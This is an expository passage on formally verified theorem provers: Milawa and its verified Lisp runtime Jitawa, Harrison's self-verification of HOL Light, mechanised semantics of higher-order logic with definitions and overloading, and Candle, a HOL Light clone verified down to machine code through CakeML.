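The user has to prove that the measure decreases at the outer call, but one argument of that call is f(n − 1, k + 1). The termination condition therefore mentions f before f has a definition. Milawa's kernel checks the proof in a halfway state in which f is a legal name but its defining equation is not yet available. The HOL4 formalisation has a matching context. The proof can still succeed without the equation. For example, if the measure is n, it decreases whatever f returns.

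The same analysis showed that some functions need no termination proof for soundness. If every recursive call is the last thing a function does, some HOL4 function always satisfies its defining equation. For example, g(x) = g(x + 1) never returns when run as a program, but the function that always returns nil satisfies the equation. The kernel still requires a termination proof for such functions, because otherwise it might run forever on some inputs.

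### From Lisp text to HOL4 functions

Davis and Myreen next had to prove that the kernel's source code is faithful to these rules. They give its length as 1,700 lines in some places and 2,000 in others, perhaps because the kernel needs 300 more lines to run on an ordinary Common Lisp system. Inside HOL4, they ran a formal definition of the Lisp parser on the source code to turn it into syntax trees.

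Proving things about syntax trees directly is tedious. Here is a Lisp function that joins two lists. In it, consp tests whether an object is a pair, car and cdr return its first and second components, and cond takes the first case whose test succeeds (t always does):

(defun append (x y) (cond ((consp x) (cons (car x) (append (cdr x) y))) (t y)))

And here is the same function written directly in HOL4's logic:

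append x y = if x is a pair, then cons (car x) (append (cdr x) y), else y.

For the HOL4 version, a short induction proves that append x (append y z) equals append (append x y) z. To prove the same of the syntax tree, one has to go through the rules for evaluating Lisp at every step. Myreen, in *Functional programs*, describes a tool that produces the HOL4 version from the syntax tree and proves that the two agree. It handles append as follows:

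1. It starts at the leaves of the tree, with theorems such as "the variable X evaluates to x".
2. It works upwards. If an expression evaluates to v, then cdr of that expression evaluates to cdr v. In this way the tool builds the HOL4 expression and its proof together.
3. At the recursive call it has no theorem about append yet. It inserts a hypothesis instead, that calling append on cdr x and y returns a(cdr x, y) for some unknown function a.
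4. At the top of the tree it has a theorem that, under this hypothesis, the body evaluates to "if x is a pair, then cons (car x) (a(cdr x, y)), else y". It defines the HOL4 function append by this expression, with append in the place of a.
5. HOL4 needs a proof that this definition terminates, and from that proof comes an induction principle: to prove a property for x, one may assume it for cdr x when x is a pair. That assumption is exactly the hypothesis from step 3, so the hypothesis disappears.

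This leaves a certificate theorem stating that whenever the Lisp code for append is present, calling it on x and y returns append x y and changes nothing else. The tool can then use this theorem at step 2 to translate a function that calls append, such as one that reverses a list. The tool converted the whole kernel this way. Functions that change the state of the system, such as the one that processes a new definition, become HOL4 functions that take the old state and return the new one. The tool does not have to be trusted, because HOL4's kernel checks every theorem it produces.

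### Faithfulness, including the switch

With the kernel in this form, Davis and Myreen proved that logic.proofp is faithful, meaning that if it accepts a proof of φ, and the axioms and theorems the proof relies on are derivable, then ⊢π φ.

They then had to deal with the switch command, which lets a user install a new checker only after proving its fidelity claim. The claim is derivable in Milawa's logic, so by the soundness theorem it is true. This means that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a proof of φ that logic.proofp accepts, and so ⊢π φ. A machine-checked proof that the logic is sound thus replaced Davis's argument on paper, on which the levels had depended.

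The fidelity claim mentions logic.proofp, but the logic starts without a definition of it. If users could define it freely, they could make it accept everything, and every fidelity claim would be trivial. Including the real definition among the axioms would have added about 90 of them. Instead, the kernel keeps a table of its own functions and accepts a definition for one of these names only if it matches the kernel's code exactly.

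The main proof concerns an invariant, a statement that stays true as the kernel processes commands. Its definition is a few hundred lines long and includes the conditions that every formula on the list of theorems is derivable, that the current checker is faithful, and that the functions in the logic match those in the Lisp system. In their slides *Towards verified theorem provers*, Myreen and Davis call the proof that each command preserves the invariant "a routine verification exercise".

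The original kernel printed only the number and name of each theorem it accepted. Davis and Myreen added a command that prints a formula on a line marked THEOREM if the kernel has already proved it. Milawa's logic has no print function, so a user cannot define a function that prints a fake line.

### Jitawa, the verified runtime

The kernel still needed a Lisp system that could compile new proof checkers at run time and process the 4 GB input file for the full chain of levels. An earlier verified Lisp interpreter was too slow and could not address enough memory. In *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, Myreen and Davis present Jitawa, a Lisp runtime built for these demands.

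The proof depends on a HOL4 model of a 64-bit x86 processor, with its registers, status flags and memory. The model covers only a subset of the instructions and defines the effect of each at the level of bytes. For example, the bytes 48 03 18 encode an instruction that adds the number stored at the address in register RAX to register RBX. The model includes the cache in which the processor keeps copies of recently used code, since a program that writes new machine code could run an outdated copy.

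Myreen and Davis first proved that short snippets of machine code carry out basic Lisp operations, such as taking the first component of a pair. They gave these snippets to a synthesis tool, which compiles HOL4 functions into machine code and proves that the code computes the same results. The tool produced Jitawa's parser, printer and compiler. The compiler translates Lisp into a small set of stack instructions, such as "push this constant" and "call that function". Each instruction is represented in memory by x86 code that carries it out, so the processor can run a compiled program directly.

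The first version had 7,500 lines of machine code and a proof of 30,000 lines. The final one has 8,200 verified x86 instructions. About 200 lines of C and 200 lines of assembly, all unverified, allocate memory and start the verified code. The verified code uses C library functions to read input and write output, and the proof assumes that these functions work.

Jitawa takes five days to run Milawa's whole chain of levels. Myreen and Davis timed Clozure Common Lisp at 16 hours for the same job, so Jitawa takes about eight times as long. On the first 4,500 commands, which take about an hour and a half, Jitawa was only 20% slower.

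### The final theorem

The theorem assumes a processor that behaves as the model describes, with enough memory and with Jitawa's code in place. If the processor receives the text of Milawa's kernel, followed by a call to the kernel's main function on any input, it eventually either stops with an error message or finishes by printing SUCCESS at the end of an output in which every formula marked THEOREM is valid.

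Milawa may stop with an error, but if a run ends in SUCCESS, every theorem it printed is true. It can stop because a proof is invalid or because Jitawa runs out of memory or encounters a number of 2³⁰ or more. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy the soundness theorem, but Jitawa completes the five-day run without an error.

The theorem holds for any input, including inputs that switch checkers, so it covers Level 11 as well as Level 1 and any checker installed later. It also made it safe for Davis and Myreen to add a command that runs a user's function on given inputs and records the answer as a theorem. The nonsensical Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem exploited a similar feature, but for Milawa on Jitawa, the HOL4 proof rules out any mismatch between a compiled function and its definition.

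### Two bugs that readers missed

The proof uncovered two mistakes in the kernel. One was a harmless omission from the initial table of how many arguments each function takes. The other let the kernel accept definitions whose parameter lists lacked the final nil that a Lisp list should have. Davis and Myreen see no way to derive a false statement from either, though the second could probably have caused undefined behaviour on an ordinary Common Lisp system.

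Both mistakes were visible in the main text of Davis's dissertation. Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct, and many careful people had reviewed the code and the dissertation. Davis and Myreen conclude that formal verification finds bugs better than code review does. That seems right, but the result is also evidence in favor of small kernels, because the reviewers had missed nothing that affected soundness.

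### What a sceptic can still doubt

Davis and Myreen list four remaining doubts:

1. HOL4 checked the proof, and HOL4 could have a bug. More likely, there could be one in its ML runtime, the C compiler that built the runtime, the operating system or the hardware.
2. The x86 model may be wrong, or a real processor may not behave as it should. The 32-bit model from which they started had undergone extensive tests against real hardware, the 64-bit version fewer.
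3. Milawa relies on the operating system to read input, write output and keep other programs out of its memory.
4. A definition in HOL4, such as that of validity, may not express what they intended.

The fourth doubt is the easiest to reduce by reading, because the definition of validity is short apart from a long list of what the primitive functions do. HOL4 also proves that T = NIL is not valid, so the definition does not make every formula valid. A definition that did would make the theorem worthless.

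They reply that a sceptic could raise much the same objections to a simple program that checks stored proofs, since it also needs a runtime, an operating system and a processor. This is fair for a single checker. But sceptics can easily write a second checker for stored proofs, whereas one for Milawa's Level 11 proofs would have to reimplement much of the prover.

Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen expected a mainstream prover to be considerably harder to verify, because ACL2 has a much larger kernel and provers like HOL Light have elaborate ML runtimes and much stronger logics. Ramana Kumar and others were already attempting a comparable proof for HOL Light. Since HOL Light and HOL4 use essentially the same logic, HOL4 cannot prove that logic sound without an additional assumption.

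## Higher-order logic formalised inside itself

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel. The outer logic of this proof is HOL Light's logic, and the inner logic is a copy of it that Harrison defined using data types and functions. The outer theorem x = x is about every object x, whereas the outer theorem that the inner formula ⌜x = x⌝ has a proof is about a tree of symbols and the rules for manipulating it.

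### A logic of functions

Everything in higher-order logic (HOL) has a type. The type bool has two members, true and false. The type ind contains "individuals", and only one axiom concerns them. For any two types σ and τ there is a type σ → τ of functions from σ to τ. A property of individuals is a function of type ind → bool, which returns true for the individuals that have the property. A property of such properties has type (ind → bool) → bool, and so on, which is why the logic is called "higher-order". A function accepts only arguments of the right type, so no property can apply to itself. This blocks Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

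A term is a variable, a constant, an application f x, or an abstraction λx. t, the function that takes x to t. For example, λx. x + 1 adds one to its argument. A formula is a term of type bool. Types can contain type variables such as α, which stand for any type, so a single theorem about lists of α covers lists of numbers and lists of functions.

HOL Light starts with only two constants, equality and a choice operator, and defines the rest of logic from them. "True" is the equation (λp. p) = (λp. p). "For all x, P x" is the equation P = (λx. true), which means P always returns true. "False" is "for all p, p", which would make every formula hold if it were true.

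The logic has ten inference rules. Anything equals itself, and equality is transitive. Equal functions applied to equal arguments give equal results. If s = t, then λx. s = λx. t, as long as x is not free in any assumption. Applying λx. t to x gives t. If p = q and p are both theorems, so is q. A user may assume any formula. If p and q each follow from the other, then p = q. The remaining two rules substitute terms for variables and types for type variables.

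HOL Light adds three axioms:

- Extensionality: (λx. f x) = f. It follows that two functions with the same values are equal.
- Choice: if P holds of anything, it holds of εP, where ε is the choice operator. HOL Light needs this axiom to derive that every formula is true or false.
- Infinity: some function from ind to ind gives different results for different arguments and yet misses some individual. On the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, adding one is such a function, because it never gives 0. No finite type has one, so ind is infinite, and HOL Light constructs the natural numbers from it.

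All further mathematics comes from definitions of new constants and new types.

### Formulas as trees, types as sets

Harrison represented inner types and inner terms as two recursive data types. For a Boolean variable p, the inner formula ⌜p = p⌝ is the tree

Comb (Comb (Equal Bool) (Var "p" Bool)) (Var "p" Bool),

in which Comb means function application. The data type also contains nonsense, such as p applied to itself, so a separate definition picks out the well-typed terms. Provability is the smallest relation between assumptions and conclusions that obeys the ten rules and the axioms. The first rule, for instance, becomes the clause "if t is well typed, then t = t is provable from no assumptions".

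In the semantics of the inner logic, each type denotes a non-empty set. Bool denotes a set of two elements, and σ → τ denotes the set of all functions from σ's set to τ's set. Each term denotes an element of its type's set, and λx. t denotes the function that maps each element a to the value of t when x is a. As in Milawa's semantics, an assignment gives values to the variables, here including type variables. A formula is valid under some assumptions if it is true in every assignment that makes all the assumptions true.

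The soundness proof, like Milawa's, goes through the rules one at a time. For example, one rule infers q from p = q and p. It is sound because if p and q denote the same truth value and p denotes true, then q denotes true.

The hard part is finding one outer type large enough to contain the sets for all inner types. The function that gives inner terms their meanings needs such a type because a function in HOL has a single result type. Suppose the inner ind denotes the natural numbers. Then ind → bool, (ind → bool) → bool and so on denote larger and larger sets, because a set always has more subsets than members. HOL builds each of its own types from ind in finitely many steps, so it cannot prove that any one of them is large enough to contain the whole sequence, as Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) explain in *HOL in HOL*.

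### One axiom more or one axiom fewer

Harrison could enlarge the outer logic or shrink the inner one, and did both. Let Con(L) be the formula expressing that L is consistent, and let ∞ be the axiom of infinity. The two results are

HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)

HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞).

The new axiom, I, states that there is a type larger than the natural numbers such that, whenever a set is smaller than this type, so is the set of all its subsets. One can therefore start from the natural numbers and take the set of all subsets any finite number of times, and the result will still be smaller than this type. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, proves that such a set exists, and Harrison saw nothing dubious in the axiom.

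A model of HOL − ∞ can be much smaller because ind can denote a set with one element. Every type without variables is then finite (bool → bool, for example, has four elements), so all the sets fit inside the natural numbers. The natural numbers also have the second property in axiom I, since a finite set has finitely many subsets. Harrison could therefore use almost the same proof script for both results. The scripts differ at the start, where one assumes the large type and the other defines it, and at the end, where the inner axiom of infinity needs its own argument.

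Gödel's theorem rules out the result between these two, HOL ⊢ Con(HOL). In each of Harrison's results, the outer logic makes a stronger assumption about infinity than the inner logic. Gödel's theorem requires some such difference, though it could be smaller. For example, HOL plus the axiom Con(HOL) would prove HOL consistent, but the proof would be uninformative.

Benzmüller and Kirchner studied how strong an assumption of infinity the inner logic can have before ordinary HOL can no longer prove it consistent. Working in Isabelle/HOL, they took an inner logic without type variables or a choice operator and added the infinitely many sentences "there are at least n individuals", one for each n. Isabelle/HOL still proves the extended logic consistent, because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, and a model with a large enough finite number of individuals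 makes all of those true.

The axiom of infinity is a single sentence with no finite model, so this argument does not apply to it. They also showed that the axiom implies each of the sentences, but the sentences together do not imply the axiom. To prove the logic with infinity and choice consistent, they needed a universe of sets. They used only seven assumptions about it and do not claim that these are the weakest possible. The development takes about 8,500 lines.

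### What the proof protects against

Harrison argues that a proof without the axiom of infinity is still useful, even though mathematicians need that axiom. His reason is that almost all implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and such a bug leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom.

HOL treats variables with the same name but different types as different variables. For example, if the first x in λx. x has type bool and the second has type α, the function ignores its argument and always returns the x of type α.

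1. Since the function ignores its argument, it gives the same result for true and for false: (λx. x) true = (λx. x) false.
2. One of the ten rules allows a user to put bool in the place of α. If the kernel does only that, both variables become x of type bool, and the function becomes the one that returns its argument.
3. The theorem in step 1 now reduces to true = false.

The kernel therefore has to rename the bound variable before substituting. HOL Light's code attempts the substitution, raises an exception if a binder has captured a variable, and starts again with a new name. Harrison modelled this function in HOL and proved that the new term means what the old one means when α denotes the set for bool, or for whichever other type replaces it. His practical worries had been about this part of the kernel, and the proof settled them.

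The model simplified the OCaml program by omitting shortcuts that compare memory addresses and replacing exceptions with ordinary return values. Strings in OCaml were mutable, so the language did not fully protect the kernel's types and terms from other code. Harrison knew of this flaw, but the model could not show it. The model also had no rules for defining new constants or types, although every user relies on them.

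A bug in HOL Light could have produced a false proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would turn up in exactly this proof. HOL Light can also log its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, which has very different internals. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, accepts that some doubt always remains.

### Set theory as a hypothesis

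*HOL with Definitions* (2014), by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added the missing rules. The team used HOL4 to check the proof, which was about a different program. They first gave each constant a tag containing its own definition, a design by Freek Wiedijk, but this made the meanings of types and terms depend on each other. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, also by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, replaced the tags with a separate theory T, which lists the types and constants introduced so far, together with the axioms.

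They also changed how the large universe of sets enters the proof. Harrison had added an axiom to HOL Light. Kumar and colleagues left the universe as a type variable, here written μ, and took a relation mem between members of μ, where mem a x means that a is an element of x. They defined is_set_theory mem to hold if mem obeys five axioms of Ernst Zermelo's set theory:

- Sets with the same elements are equal.
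- For any set and any property, there is a set of exactly those elements that have the property.
- Every set has a set of all its subsets.
- The elements of a set's elements form a set.
- Any two objects form a set.

The existence of an infinite set is a separate assumption. Choice needs no such assumption, because the outer logic's choice operator supplies it.

These assumptions are hypotheses of the theorems, so they stay visible on each theorem that depends on them, whereas an axiom added to the prover would be available to every later proof. The reader still has to believe that some μ satisfies the hypotheses, because otherwise the theorems are vacuously true and useless.

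HOL4 can prove that the five axioms alone have a model, in which μ is the natural numbers and n is an element of m if the nth binary digit of m, counting from 0 on the right, is 1. In this model, 0 is the empty set, 1 contains only 0, and 3, which is 11 in binary, contains 0 and 1.

However, every set in this universe is finite. If μ were fixed as the natural numbers, the assumption that an infinite set exists would be provably false, and any theorem that relied on it would be vacuous. With μ left open, HOL4 can neither prove the assumption nor refute it.

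### The soundness theorem

Write T, H |- c if the inner rules derive c from the assumptions H in the theory T. A model of T is an interpretation of its types and constants that makes its axioms true. Write T, H |= c if, in every model of T, c is true whenever all of H are. The outer logic proves

is_set_theory mem → for all T, H and c, if T, H |- c, then T, H |= c.

If inner HOL proves a formula from a theory T, the formula is true in every model of T. This soundness theorem does not assume that an infinite set exists. It also does not show that T is consistent, because if T has no models, every formula is trivially true in all of them. HOL4 can therefore prove this much about its own logic without contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

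To show consistency, Kumar and colleagues proved that the three axioms of HOL Light, extended with any number of definitions, have a model if mem satisfies is_set_theory and μ contains an infinite set. In that model, the formula x = y, for two Boolean variables, is false when x is true and y is false, so by soundness the inner rules cannot prove it. If the inner logic omits the axiom of infinity, the same argument works without assuming an infinite set, which gives the counterpart of Harrison's second result.

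The researchers regard this consistency proof as good evidence that they defined the meaning of HOL correctly. In the early 1990s, the developers of ProofPower, another HOL prover, carefully wrote a formal specification of HOL's semantics but proved nothing about it, and the researchers later found several errors in it.

Substitution remained the most laborious part. The soundness of the two substitution rules took up about 60% of the lines in Harrison's main proof script. Kumar and colleagues translated terms into a form due to de Bruijn, which has no variable names and uses a number to identify the λ each bound variable belongs to. This makes variable capture impossible. Their version of Harrison's central lemma about substituting types needed 47 lines of proof, plus 166 for the translation, compared with 377 in his.

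### New constants and new types

Early versions of HOL were inconsistent because they allowed a definition to mention type variables that did not appear in the type of the new constant. Suppose a user defines a Boolean constant c as "any two members of α are equal". The type of c is bool, so c is the same constant whatever α stands for. But c is true if α has only one member and false if α is bool, so true = false is provable.

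Kumar and colleagues call an extension of a theory sound if every model of the old theory can be extended to a model of the new one without changing the meaning of anything in the old one. They proved that each way of introducing types and constants is sound. Adding an arbitrary axiom may not be, so they dealt with HOL Light's three axioms individually.

To define a new type, a user chooses an existing type and a property, and proves that at least one member of the existing type has the property. This proof is necessary because HOL assumes that no type is empty. The members of the new type correspond to the members of the existing type that have the property. For example, the property "b is true" picks out one member of bool and so gives a type with one member. In the model, the new type denotes the chosen subset. The soundness proof took about 400 lines, mostly because the rule introduces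 a type, two functions for converting to and from it, and two axioms at once.

The rule for constants was itself new. Other HOL systems had a rule that started from a theorem such as "there is an x with x > 3" and introduced a constant c with the axiom c > 3. This rule depends on a prior definition of "there is", and it restricts the types of the new constants more than necessary. Arthan designed a replacement that needs only equality:

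from x₁ = t₁, …, xₙ = tₙ |- p, introduce constants c₁, …, cₙ with the axiom p[c₁/x₁, …, cₙ/xₙ].

The notation p[c₁/x₁, …] means p with the constants in place of the variables. The witnesses t₁, …, tₙ show that p can be satisfied. The rule requires the variables to be distinct and p to contain no other free variables. Each witness must have no free variables, and every type variable in it must also occur in its type. This condition on type variables excludes the faulty definition of c above.

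For example, the assumption x = 5 implies x > 3, so a user can introduce c with the single axiom c > 3. Nobody can then prove that c = 5. If the user later replaces 5 with 7, every proof about c still works. An ordinary definition c = t is the special case in which p is x = t.

The soundness proof is about 200 lines long and interprets each new constant as the value of its witness. The new axiom is then true, because p is true whenever each variable equals its witness. Only the proof uses the witnesses. Other models can give c any value above 3, whereas in the 2014 version c always had the same meaning as its witness. According to the paper, this proof cleared the way for provers to adopt the rule.

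They also used the inner rules as the specification for a kernel in the programming language CakeML, from which the verified prover Candle grew.

### Constants with several definitions

Isabelle/HOL allows definitions that this model does not cover. One constant can have different definitions at different types, so that 0 can be a number at one type and a matrix at another. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020), in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, extended the HOL4 formalisation to this case. Overloading can cause a contradiction even when each definition looks reasonable. Suppose c can have a separate definition at every type, and a user makes two definitions:

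1. N is a new type whose members correspond to the Booleans that equal true or equal c.
2. At type bool, c is the formula "N has at least two members".

If c is true, N has one member, so c is false. If c is false, N has two members, so c is true. This contradiction arises because N and c depend on each other.

Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu had proved on paper that overloading is safe if no constant has two definitions that apply to the same type and no chain of dependencies between definitions is infinite. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach checked the argument in HOL4 and found two mistakes, both of which they could fix.

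The first mistake was another case of variable capture. The paper proof replaced type variables before giving terms their meaning, which forced an x of type α and an x of type bool to have the same value whenever α became bool. The HOL4 version keeps the two variables distinct by postponing the replacement. The other mistake was a false lemma about which types a definition depends on, and repairing the argument required a broader notion of dependency. Popescu had found this problem independently and proposed a slightly different repair for each mistake.

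The proof also needed a different kind of model. Overloading lets a later definition change what an earlier constant means, so the model can't be extended one definition at a time, as it can without overloading. Instead, the proof constructs the whole model at once by following the dependencies. The construction and its proof take about 5,500 lines, compared with about 700 for soundness.

The result still assumes a universe with an infinite set. In 2020 it did not include a program to check the conditions, which Isabelle must do whenever a user overloads a constant, and nobody had yet verified an algorithm for that check. The formalisation also leaves out other features of Isabelle, such as its metalogic, the small logic in which Isabelle expresses the rules of HOL. Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf have formalised that metalogic and verified a proof checker for it.

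## Candle: a verified HOL Light compiled by a verified compiler

The soundness theorem for inner HOL is about rules that act on syntax trees. HOL Light is an OCaml program into which users type further OCaml programs, and the theorem does not connect any of that code to the rules. In *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, Abrahamsson (2022) traces the attempt to close this gap to a 2011 conference talk on Milawa's verified runtime, after which Freek Wiedijk asked, "Can you do the same for HOL Light, please?"

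Candle (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) is a clone of HOL Light that has been verified in HOL4 down to its machine code. The proof depends on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is also verified in HOL4.

### Functions and programs

CakeML is a dialect of Standard ML with higher-order functions, user-defined data types, modules, exceptions and mutable references. HOL4 contains a formal definition of what each CakeML program does, and the CakeML compiler is a function defined in HOL4.

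Kumar, who verified the first version of the compiler, distinguishes algorithms, which are HOL4 functions, from implementations, which are syntax trees for CakeML programs. As with the two versions of append in Milawa, the function is easier to prove things about, but a compiler needs the syntax tree.

Two tools connect functions with programs:

- Evaluation in the logic uses a function's equations as rewrite rules. For example, map f applies the function f to every member of a list. Given map length [[1; 1]; [2]; []], HOL4 produces the theorem that this expression equals [2; 1; 0]. Every rewriting step goes through HOL4's kernel.
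- Translation takes a HOL4 function and produces a CakeML program, together with a certificate theorem that the program computes the function. This is the reverse of what Davis and Myreen did with Milawa's Lisp code.

### Compiling the compiler inside the logic

A verified compiler gives a weaker guarantee if an unverified compiler has to compile it, as with CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq. Its developers use Rocq to convert the verified algorithm to OCaml and compile the result with OCaml's compiler, so both steps belong to the trusted base.

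Kumar's solution is called proof-grounded bootstrapping. Let C be the compiler as a HOL4 function.

1. Prove that C is correct, meaning that for every CakeML program p, the low-level code C(p) behaves as the definition of CakeML requires of p.
2. Translate C into a CakeML program P. The certificate theorem is that P computes C. For Kumar's compiler, P consisted of 247 declarations.
3. Evaluate C(P) in the logic. This gives a theorem C(P) = B, where B is a concrete list of instructions.
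4. Apply step 1 to the program P. It follows that B behaves like P, and by step 2, P computes C. So B is a low-level implementation of the compiler, and HOL4 has proved that it is correct.

HOL4's kernel checks every step of this compilation. Compiler writers often compile a compiler with itself, but normally outside any logic, so the result is only as trustworthy as the compiler they started with. Evaluating C by rewriting is slow, but it has to happen only once, because B can do all later compilations.

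The same steps work for programs other than compilers. Replacing P in steps 2 and 3 with the translation of another HOL4 function produces verified low-level code for that function.

Kumar's B was in a simple bytecode, which a second, much smaller compiler turned into x86-64 machine code. The team verified this second compiler by the more laborious methods that Myreen and Davis had used for Jitawa. The current compiler produces machine code directly. Either way, the trusted base still contains HOL4, the processor model, and the step that writes the bytes to a file. The CakeML team has also run compiled programs on a processor verified in HOL4.

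### The kernel in three layers

Candle's kernel exists in three forms, and a proof connects each to the next:

1. The rules of inner HOL define which formulas are derivable from a given theory. These are the rules that Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved sound.
2. The kernel functions are HOL4 functions that closely follow HOL Light's OCaml code. HOL Light's kernel stores its types, constants and axioms in mutable references and signals errors with exceptions. HOL4 has neither, so, as in the HOL4 version of Milawa's kernel, each function returns a new state, here with either a result or an error. The proof is that if a kernel function receives well-formed arguments, any theorem it returns is derivable by the rules.
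3. The CakeML code comes from the translator, with a certificate theorem for each function.

Abrahamsson first used this kernel in a checker for proofs in the OpenTheory format, which HOL provers use to exchange proofs. The checker reads a file and calls a kernel function for each step. All its code is known in advance, so Abrahamsson could go through the program and prove that it calls the kernel properly.

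### Why user code is the hard case

Users of an LCF-style interactive prover write their own tactics after its developers have verified it, and these tactics run in the same process as the kernel, with access to the same memory. Milawa also runs new code, but a user must prove the fidelity claim for a new checker before using it. Candle's users don't have to prove anything about their tactics, so its soundness theorem has to cover every program a user might enter.

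There are several ways in which such a program might produce a false theorem:

- It could build a theorem directly. In the kernel, a theorem is a list of assumptions and a conclusion, joined by a constructor called Sequent. A program that could use Sequent could join anything it liked.
- It could change the references in which the kernel stores its axioms and definitions.
- It could call a kernel function with a malformed argument.

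HOL provers usually rely on the type system of their programming language to stop user code from constructing theorems directly. In Candle, the type system provides only part of this protection. Before running any user code, Candle also checks the program text to ensure that it does not use the kernel's constructors to build values. Code may still use them in pattern matching, which takes a theorem apart without making a new one. Kernel functions are therefore the only source of new theorems.

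To prove that this works, Abrahamsson and colleagues defined when a value is safe. A theorem is safe if the rules of inner HOL can derive it in the current theory. Other values, such as lists and pairs, are safe if everything inside them is safe. The constructors themselves and the kernel's references are not safe values, so no user program can access them. The main lemma is that if safe code starts in a state where all accessible values are safe, it can reach only states where this is still true.

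The proof follows the execution of the program step by step. Most steps only move existing values around, as when a program puts a theorem in a list, passes it to a function or discards it. Only a call to a kernel function can create a theorem, and the earlier proofs about the kernel cover those calls. Harrison's model of HOL Light could not represent mutable strings, but this is not a problem for Candle because strings in CakeML, as in Standard ML, are immutable.

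One difficulty is that CakeML's formal semantics has almost no types. A function value contains code and the values of its variables, but not the type of argument it expects. For example, the kernel function ASSUME takes a formula p and returns the theorem that p follows from p. Its certificate theorem applies only if the argument is a term, but the definition of a safe value also allows the number 3 as an argument. The type checker would reject ASSUME 3, but the semantics does not record that decision.

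Abrahamsson and colleagues solved this by adding a line to ASSUME that tests whether the argument is a variable, without using the answer. According to the semantics, running this test on the number 3 is a type error, and the program gets stuck. So if a run does not get stuck, the argument must have been a term. The compiler removes the line as dead code, so it does not slow the prover down.

### An interactive loop that contains the compiler

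The remaining step is to show that Candle never gets stuck. This is a property of its interactive loop, which repeatedly reads a user's input, runs it and prints the result. Kumar had already built such a loop for CakeML, partly from verified machine code written by other means. Candle's loop is an ordinary CakeML program that uses a new operation, Eval, to run code it receives while running.

Suppose a user types the following, which joins two lists:

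let x = [1] @ [2];;

1. The loop parses the text and runs CakeML's type checker on it. If the checker rejects the code, the user gets an error message.
2. The loop adds code that prints the value of x and code that reads the next input.
3. Eval compiles everything to machine code, puts the machine code in the memory of the running process and jumps to it.
4. If the code raises an exception, the loop reports it and discards the new type information. Otherwise x is available for later inputs.

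CakeML's type system comes with a theorem that well-typed programs never get stuck. The theorem covers the user's code but not the loop, which calls Eval. Eval does not fit into the type system, so users cannot call it themselves, and Abrahamsson and colleagues proved by hand that the loop never gets stuck.

Candle's developers did not need to prove that its read-eval-print loop does what a user would expect. If the loop misread an input, the user might prove a theorem they had not intended, but it would still be a theorem. The developers could therefore leave much of the code for reading and printing unverified and let users replace it.

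### The end-to-end theorem

The compiler's correctness theorem is about input and output, so the final theorem about Candle must be too. A soundness theorem about ordinary output would be false, since a user can make the prover print "1 = 2". Candle's kernel therefore has its own output channel, which user code can write to only through the kernel function print_thm. The check on user code also rejects any program that mentions this channel.

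The theorem assumes a processor that behaves as the model describes, with Candle's machine code in memory and the program counter at its start. Then Candle never gets stuck, and for every text s that it writes to the kernel's channel,

there are T, H and c such that T, H |- c and s = print(T, H, c).

Here T, H |- c means, as before, that inner HOL derives c from the assumptions H in the theory T. The printed text includes T because the meaning of a formula depends on the theory's definitions and axioms. For the theorem "true", for example, the output contains the definition of "true", the constant for equality, and the types bool and fun. The format is hard to read, but one can recover the theorem and its theory from it unambiguously.

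The compiled program may also stop early if it runs out of memory. As with Milawa, this does not make anything it has already printed false.

The theorem shows only that c is derivable. It therefore covers faithfulness and the runtime (properties B and C), and HOL4 can prove it without an assumption about large sets. Together with the soundness theorem for inner HOL, which has a hypothesis about a universe of sets, it implies that c is true in every model of T.

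According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, print_thm writes to standard output by default, along with ordinary output, so someone who sees only the terminal cannot tell a line printed by the kernel from an imitation printed by a user's program. A sceptic checking somebody else's proof should redirect print_thm's output, for instance to a separate file. This requires changing a C function, which Candle's correctness proof does not cover anyway.

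### Fast computation in the kernel

A verified kernel does not have to stay small if its developers extend the proof whenever they add to the kernel. Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) added a function for computation this way in *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*.

HOL has no rule for calculating, so HOL provers calculate by rewriting. To prove that the sum of the list [5; 9; 1] is 15, they repeatedly look for an equation that matches some part of the expression, apply it, and rebuild the expression around the result. In HOL Light, even the number 5 is an expression, Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0)), where Bit0 n means 2n and Bit1 n means 2n + 1, so adding two numbers takes many steps.

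Candle's new kernel function converts the expression to a more convenient data type, computes the answer with CakeML's own arithmetic, converts it back and returns the theorem that the two expressions are equal. Abrahamsson and Myreen had to prove that the rules of inner HOL could have derived the same theorem. They started with addition. Let ⌜m⌝ be the inner expression for the number m. They needed to show that for all m and n, the rules derive

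⌜m⌝ + ⌜n⌝ = ⌜m + n⌝.

The first + is a symbol of the inner logic, and the second is addition in HOL4. The proof uses unary numbers, in which 3 is Suc (Suc (Suc 0)) and Suc means "add one". For unary numbers, the equation follows by induction on m from the two equations that define addition, 0 + n = n and Suc m + n = Suc (m + n). The remaining step is to show that the rules can derive that each binary number equals its unary form.

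Candle never carries out this derivation, which only has to exist, as with the fidelity claim in Milawa. But in Candle's case, HOL4 checked the justification before Candle ran.

The kernel starts without numbers, and a user could define + to mean something else. The function therefore requires theorems showing that + and the other operations satisfy the expected equations. Later versions added pairs, conditions and recursive functions, with the user supplying equations already proved in Candle. The function accepts only a simple sublanguage in which all data consists of numbers and pairs.

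*Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2025) compares Candle with the computation tools of three other provers. The times are in seconds.

| Task | Candle | HOL4 | HOL Light | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 1,024 | under 0.001 | 127 | 17.6 | 2,451 |
| All primes up to 2,048 | 0.009 | 24.2 | 83.4 | 132 |
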